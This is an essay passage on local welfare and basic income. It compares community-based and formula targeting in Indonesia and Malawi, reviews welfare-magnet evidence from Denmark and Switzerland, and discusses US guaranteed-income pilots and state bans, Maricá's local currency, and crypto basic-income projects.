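Of the tasks involved in welfare, local people should be best at choosing recipients. In countries where most people have no payslip, governments often use a proxy means test, in which officials estimate how well off a household is from things they can see, such as its house, livestock and number of children. The alternative is to ask neighbours which households are poor.

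Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, compared three ways of choosing welfare recipients in 640 Indonesian villages and urban neighbourhoods. They worked with the government to hand out one-time payments of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. In a random third of the places, officials chose the recipients with a formula. In another third, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. In the rest, residents ranked the households and officials then applied the formula to those near the bottom. The number of recipients in each place was fixed beforehand.

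A survey had already measured how much households spent, so the researchers could count each method's mistakes. The formula misclassified 30% of households and the residents' meetings misclassified 33%. Even the formula, the more accurate of the two overall, missed about half of the poor. The meetings were at least as good as the formula at finding the very poorest. With a realistic monthly payment, the formula would have cut the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% and the meetings to 32.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

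Residents liked the meetings far more than the formula. Complaint boxes collected 1.7 complaints per neighbourhood under the formula and 0.6 after the meetings. Among neighbourhood heads, 94% thought the meetings were an appropriate method, compared with 57% for the formula. The meetings also cost less, at $65 per village compared with $146 for the formula, or $110 compared with $153 if residents' time is included.

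Favouritism doesn't explain why the meetings made more mistakes than the formula. Organisers invited only local leaders to half of the meetings, and these made no more errors than open meetings. Leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points less likely to get money when residents chose than when the formula did. Tiredness is part of the explanation, because ranking 75 households takes at least 363 comparisons. The meetings were more accurate than the formula for households they discussed early and less accurate for those they discussed at the end.

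Residents also had a different idea of poverty. When two households spent the same amount, they tended to rank a widow's as poorer. The government would count that as a mistake, but the residents may have been thinking about how well each household could support itself. The trial's main limit is the size of the payment. A leader who wouldn't cheat over $3 might do so over $10 a month, the amount Indonesia's national programme paid.

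Village chiefs in Malawi inherit their position and almost never lose it. They chose which households received fertiliser vouchers and food aid worth about $72. Basurto, Dupas and Robinson (2020), in *Decentralization and efficiency of subsidy targeting*, followed 1,559 households and worked out which ones a formula would have chosen instead.

| | Chiefs | Formula | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
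| Farm supplies, 2011 | 15.8% | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| Farm supplies, 2012 | 14.4% | 10.9% | 12.9% |
| Food, 2012 | 15.1% | 13.7% | 16.2% |

The percentages are the share of households that should have received help but didn't, with need measured by food spending. By this measure, the chiefs did no better than a lottery. But in 2012 their mistakes were smaller than a lottery's, because they mostly misjudged households close to the cutoff for help. The table also overstates the formula's accuracy, because Basurto and colleagues built the formula from the same households' answers. With a formula built from a national survey, only the 2011 gap between the chiefs and the formula remains clear.

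Chiefs favoured their relatives, who were 12 percentage points more likely to get food. This did limited damage because the relatives were about as poor as everyone else. The chiefs also had information that a formula couldn't capture, and gave more food to families that had just suffered a drought or flood. Some gave fertiliser to the farmers who would grow the most with it, even if they weren't the poorest. This happened mainly in villages where people share a lot with their neighbours, so the extra maize may still have reached poorer families.

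Malawians seem content with their chiefs. In a 2008–09 national survey, 71% wanted traditional leaders to have more influence in local government. This is a weaker endorsement than the one in Indonesia, because it covers everything chiefs do.

### Do higher benefits attract newcomers?

Evidence from Denmark seemed to confirm the fear that places with generous welfare attract people who need support. In 2002 Denmark sharply cut benefits for immigrants from outside the European Union during their first seven years of residence. It reversed the cut in 2012 and reintroduced it in 2015. In 2020 the economists Ole Agersnap, Amalie Jensen and Henrik Kleven estimated that a 10% cut in benefits reduced net immigration by 13%, an elasticity of 1.3.

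Adema (2026), in *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis*, argues that the true effect of benefits on immigration is much smaller. One problem is the use of net immigration (arrivals minus departures). Suppose 10,000 people arrive each year and 7,000 leave, and a 10% benefit cut reduces arrivals by 280. Arrivals fall by 2.8%, an elasticity of 0.28. But net immigration falls from 3,000 to 2,720, or 9.3%, so the same drop in arrivals gives an elasticity of 0.93.

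The original study also counted only migrants aged 30 and over, and measured immigration by the yearly change in their number. Migrants who already lived in Denmark and turned 30 therefore counted as new arrivals. When Adema instead used records of people entering and leaving, the shortfall after the 2002 cut shrank from 3,900 people a year to 1,900. Many of Denmark's immigrants had come from Iraq and Afghanistan, and after 2001 fewer people left those countries for any Nordic country.

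Allowing for all this, Adema puts the elasticity at no more than 0.28 for arrivals and 0.14 for the number of migrants living in Denmark, and neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. These figures may still be too high, because Denmark tightened its asylum rules at the same time. The estimate for asylum applications is larger, at 0.77, but very uncertain.

Moving between towns is easier than moving between countries, so Switzerland may be a better guide to local welfare. Immigration Policy Lab's *Do welfare benefits determine where immigrants move?* covers everyone who received social assistance in Switzerland from 2005 to 2015. If a municipality of 10,000 people raised its monthly benefit by 100 francs, it could expect 1.2 extra Swiss recipients a year and no extra immigrants. Recipients who moved from a low-benefit municipality to a high-benefit one could have gained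 142 francs a month, but immigrants who moved gained only 22 on average. They mostly went where housing was cheap and people from their own country lived.

Newcomers attracted by a higher benefit add little to a council's costs. Suppose a municipality has 300 recipients and raises their benefit from 1,000 to 1,100 francs a month. The rise costs 360,000 francs a year, and the newcomers add about 16,000. If they all stayed, the extra cost would reach about 158,000 francs after ten years. Councils can therefore top up a national payment without worrying much about attracting new recipients. The Swiss study can't show what would happen if one town paid a basic income large enough to live on and its neighbours paid nothing.

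### City pilots after the pandemic money

The 122 American guaranteed-income pilots were also an experiment in local welfare. They took place in 33 states and Washington, D.C., with 45 in California. Most chose recipients partly by where they lived, and charities usually ran the pilots. Rodriguez, Kagawa and colleagues, in *Recent Guaranteed-Income Pilots Offer Lessons for Program Design and Implementation*, found that private donors alone paid for 51 of 103 programmes, public money alone paid for 11, and the other 41 used both.

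Much of the public money came from the American Rescue Plan, the federal pandemic package of 2021. Cities had to commit it by the end of 2024 and spend it by the end of 2026. Most pilots stopped on schedule, after an average of 18 months. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, is an exception. It had used $42 million of federal money to pay 3,250 residents $500 a month for two years, and in November 2025 it set aside $7.5 million of its own money for a continuing programme. At $500 a month, that would support 1,250 people for a year.

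Few cities could afford cash payments much beyond the scale of a pilot. Los Angeles spent $38.4 million on its one-year pilot, which paid $1,000 a month, according to Corinth and Mayhew. Paying that amount to all of the city's roughly three million adults would cost $36 billion a year, nearly three times the city's budget.

Several states have banned local guaranteed income programmes. Arkansas was the first, in 2023 (Capital & Main, a news site), and South Dakota, Idaho and Iowa followed in 2024 (Hammon, *States Are Banning Guaranteed Income Programs*, 2024). Idaho's law still allows payments that require people to look for work, take a job or attend training, and South Dakota's directs the attorney general to sue towns that break it (Route Fifty, *States take aim at local basic income programs*, 2024). The Kansas legislature passed a bill in March 2025 that covers only programmes using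 tax revenue, so a charity could still pay people there (*House Bill No. 2101*, 2025). In 2024 the Texas Supreme Court stopped Harris County from paying $500 a month to more than 1,900 households, after the attorney general argued that the state constitution forbids gifts of public money.

The Foundation for Government Accountability, a think tank, has promoted the bans. Its *Guaranteed Failure* argues that the payments lead to less work, don't improve health and are meant to build a case for a national UBI. The first two claims fit the large trial in Texas and Illinois. They give a city reasons not to make the payments, but they don't explain why the state should decide for the city. In Iowa, senators who opposed the ban called it undemocratic, and one pointed out that colleagues' families had taken federal farm subsidies (Michigan Public's *After a boom in cash aid to tackle poverty* (2024)).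 A state does have an interest in local spending because it will have to help if a town runs out of money, but pilots funded by donors and federal grants hardly create that risk.

The bans probably affected few programmes, because Arkansas, South Dakota, Idaho, Iowa and Kansas had at most two pilots each from 2017 to 2025. Texas had six. Elsewhere, supporters have turned to state governments, which can raise more money than cities. In February 2026, Legislators for Guaranteed Income counted more than 20 bills in 11 states for some form of statewide programme (*Guaranteed Income Policies Proposed at the State Level*, 2026), though these bills may not lead to payments.

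### Maricá's own currency

Maricá, a Brazilian city of about 200,000 people near Rio de Janeiro, has gone much further than any American city. In 2019 it expanded an existing benefit to about 42,000 residents, who each received 130 mumbucas a month. The mumbuca is a local currency that people spend with a card or phone, and it is worth one Brazilian real. By 2024 the scheme reached around 90,000 people and paid each of them over 200 mumbucas a month. It is a guaranteed income, not a UBI, because recipients must have a low or modest household income and have lived in the city for several years.

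Only businesses registered in Maricá accept mumbucas, so recipients have to spend them locally. A community bank runs the system and uses fees from shops to make cheap loans. But the currency can't keep money in the city for long. A grocer who buys rice from São Paulo has to change mumbucas into reais to pay for it. Recipients also can't use mumbucas at a cheaper shop in the next town.

The scheme works mainly because Maricá has oil. Offshore fields have brought the city more than two billion reais in a good year, and paying 90,000 people 200 mumbucas a month costs about 216 million reais a year. A town without oil could copy the currency but would need another way to fund the payments. Maricá's oil income also depends on national politics. In 2012 Brazil's Congress voted to share oil royalties more widely among states and cities, and Maricá kept its share only because the Supreme Court suspended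 the change the next year.

### Basic incomes without a government

Several projects try to pay a basic income in digital currency to anyone in the world who joins. They have to stop people from joining more than once, which Maricá can do with its register of residents. If 100 people share a fund equally and one of them opens 99 fake accounts, that person collects about half the money.

| | Identity check | What gives the payment value | Reach |
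|---|---|---|---|
| World | Iris scan | What buyers will pay for newly issued tokens | More than 16 million people scanned by late 2025 |
| GoodDollar | Face scan | Mainly returns on money that supporters deposit | Hundreds of thousands of users, who get a few cents a day at most |
| Circles | Other users vouch for you | Goods that other users will sell for it | Small local networks |

World, which Altman co-founded as Worldcoin, has the strictest check, an iris scan, and the widest reach. But the scan can't stop someone from registering and then selling the account. It also creates a record that people can never change, and regulators in Spain, Kenya and Brazil have restricted the project over how it collected this data or paid people for it.

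World's payments are also small and irregular. The project set aside 75% of its ten billion tokens for users, or less than one for each person on Earth. A token was worth over $11 at its peak in March 2024 and less than $1 by the end of 2025.

GoodDollar has a clearer source of money but far too little of it. It would need $730 million in deposits earning 5% to pay 100,000 people a dollar a day.

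Circles operates without a fund. Each user issues one unit of personal currency an hour, and all balances shrink by about 7% a year, so nobody gains much by hoarding. Fake accounts are harmless in principle, because nobody has to accept currency from an account they don't trust. It is difficult to find people who will accept the currency for bread or rent. In a Berlin pilot, a cooperative used outside money to let shops change some of their Circles into euros.

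Unlike a government, none of these projects can tax the owners of machines to pay for a basic income. A digital currency can share only what its users and investors choose to put in.

### What the successes have in common

The schemes that reached people reliably had funding suited to the risk they covered. Friendly societies could pay sick members from dues because only a few members were ill at once. Maricá funds its payments from oil revenue, which doesn't fall when local businesses close. Philadelphia's relief committee and the American pilots relied on donations or temporary grants, and most of their payments stopped when that money ran out.

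The successful schemes also made it hard to spend the money on anything but benefits. Members of a friendly society owned the fund and could see who was drawing on it. Indonesian villagers chose who got the cash, but they couldn't reduce the number of recipients or use the money to mend a road, and the organisers posted the recipients' names in public. American states, by contrast, can decide whether to give poor families cash at all, and many have mostly stopped.

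When a national government sends money to a town whose main employers have automated, it could therefore let the council judge who needs extra help, but set in law how much must reach residents. It would also need to protect people whom their neighbours dislike, because American officials often treated Black mothers unfairly, even though villagers in Indonesia were fair to widows.
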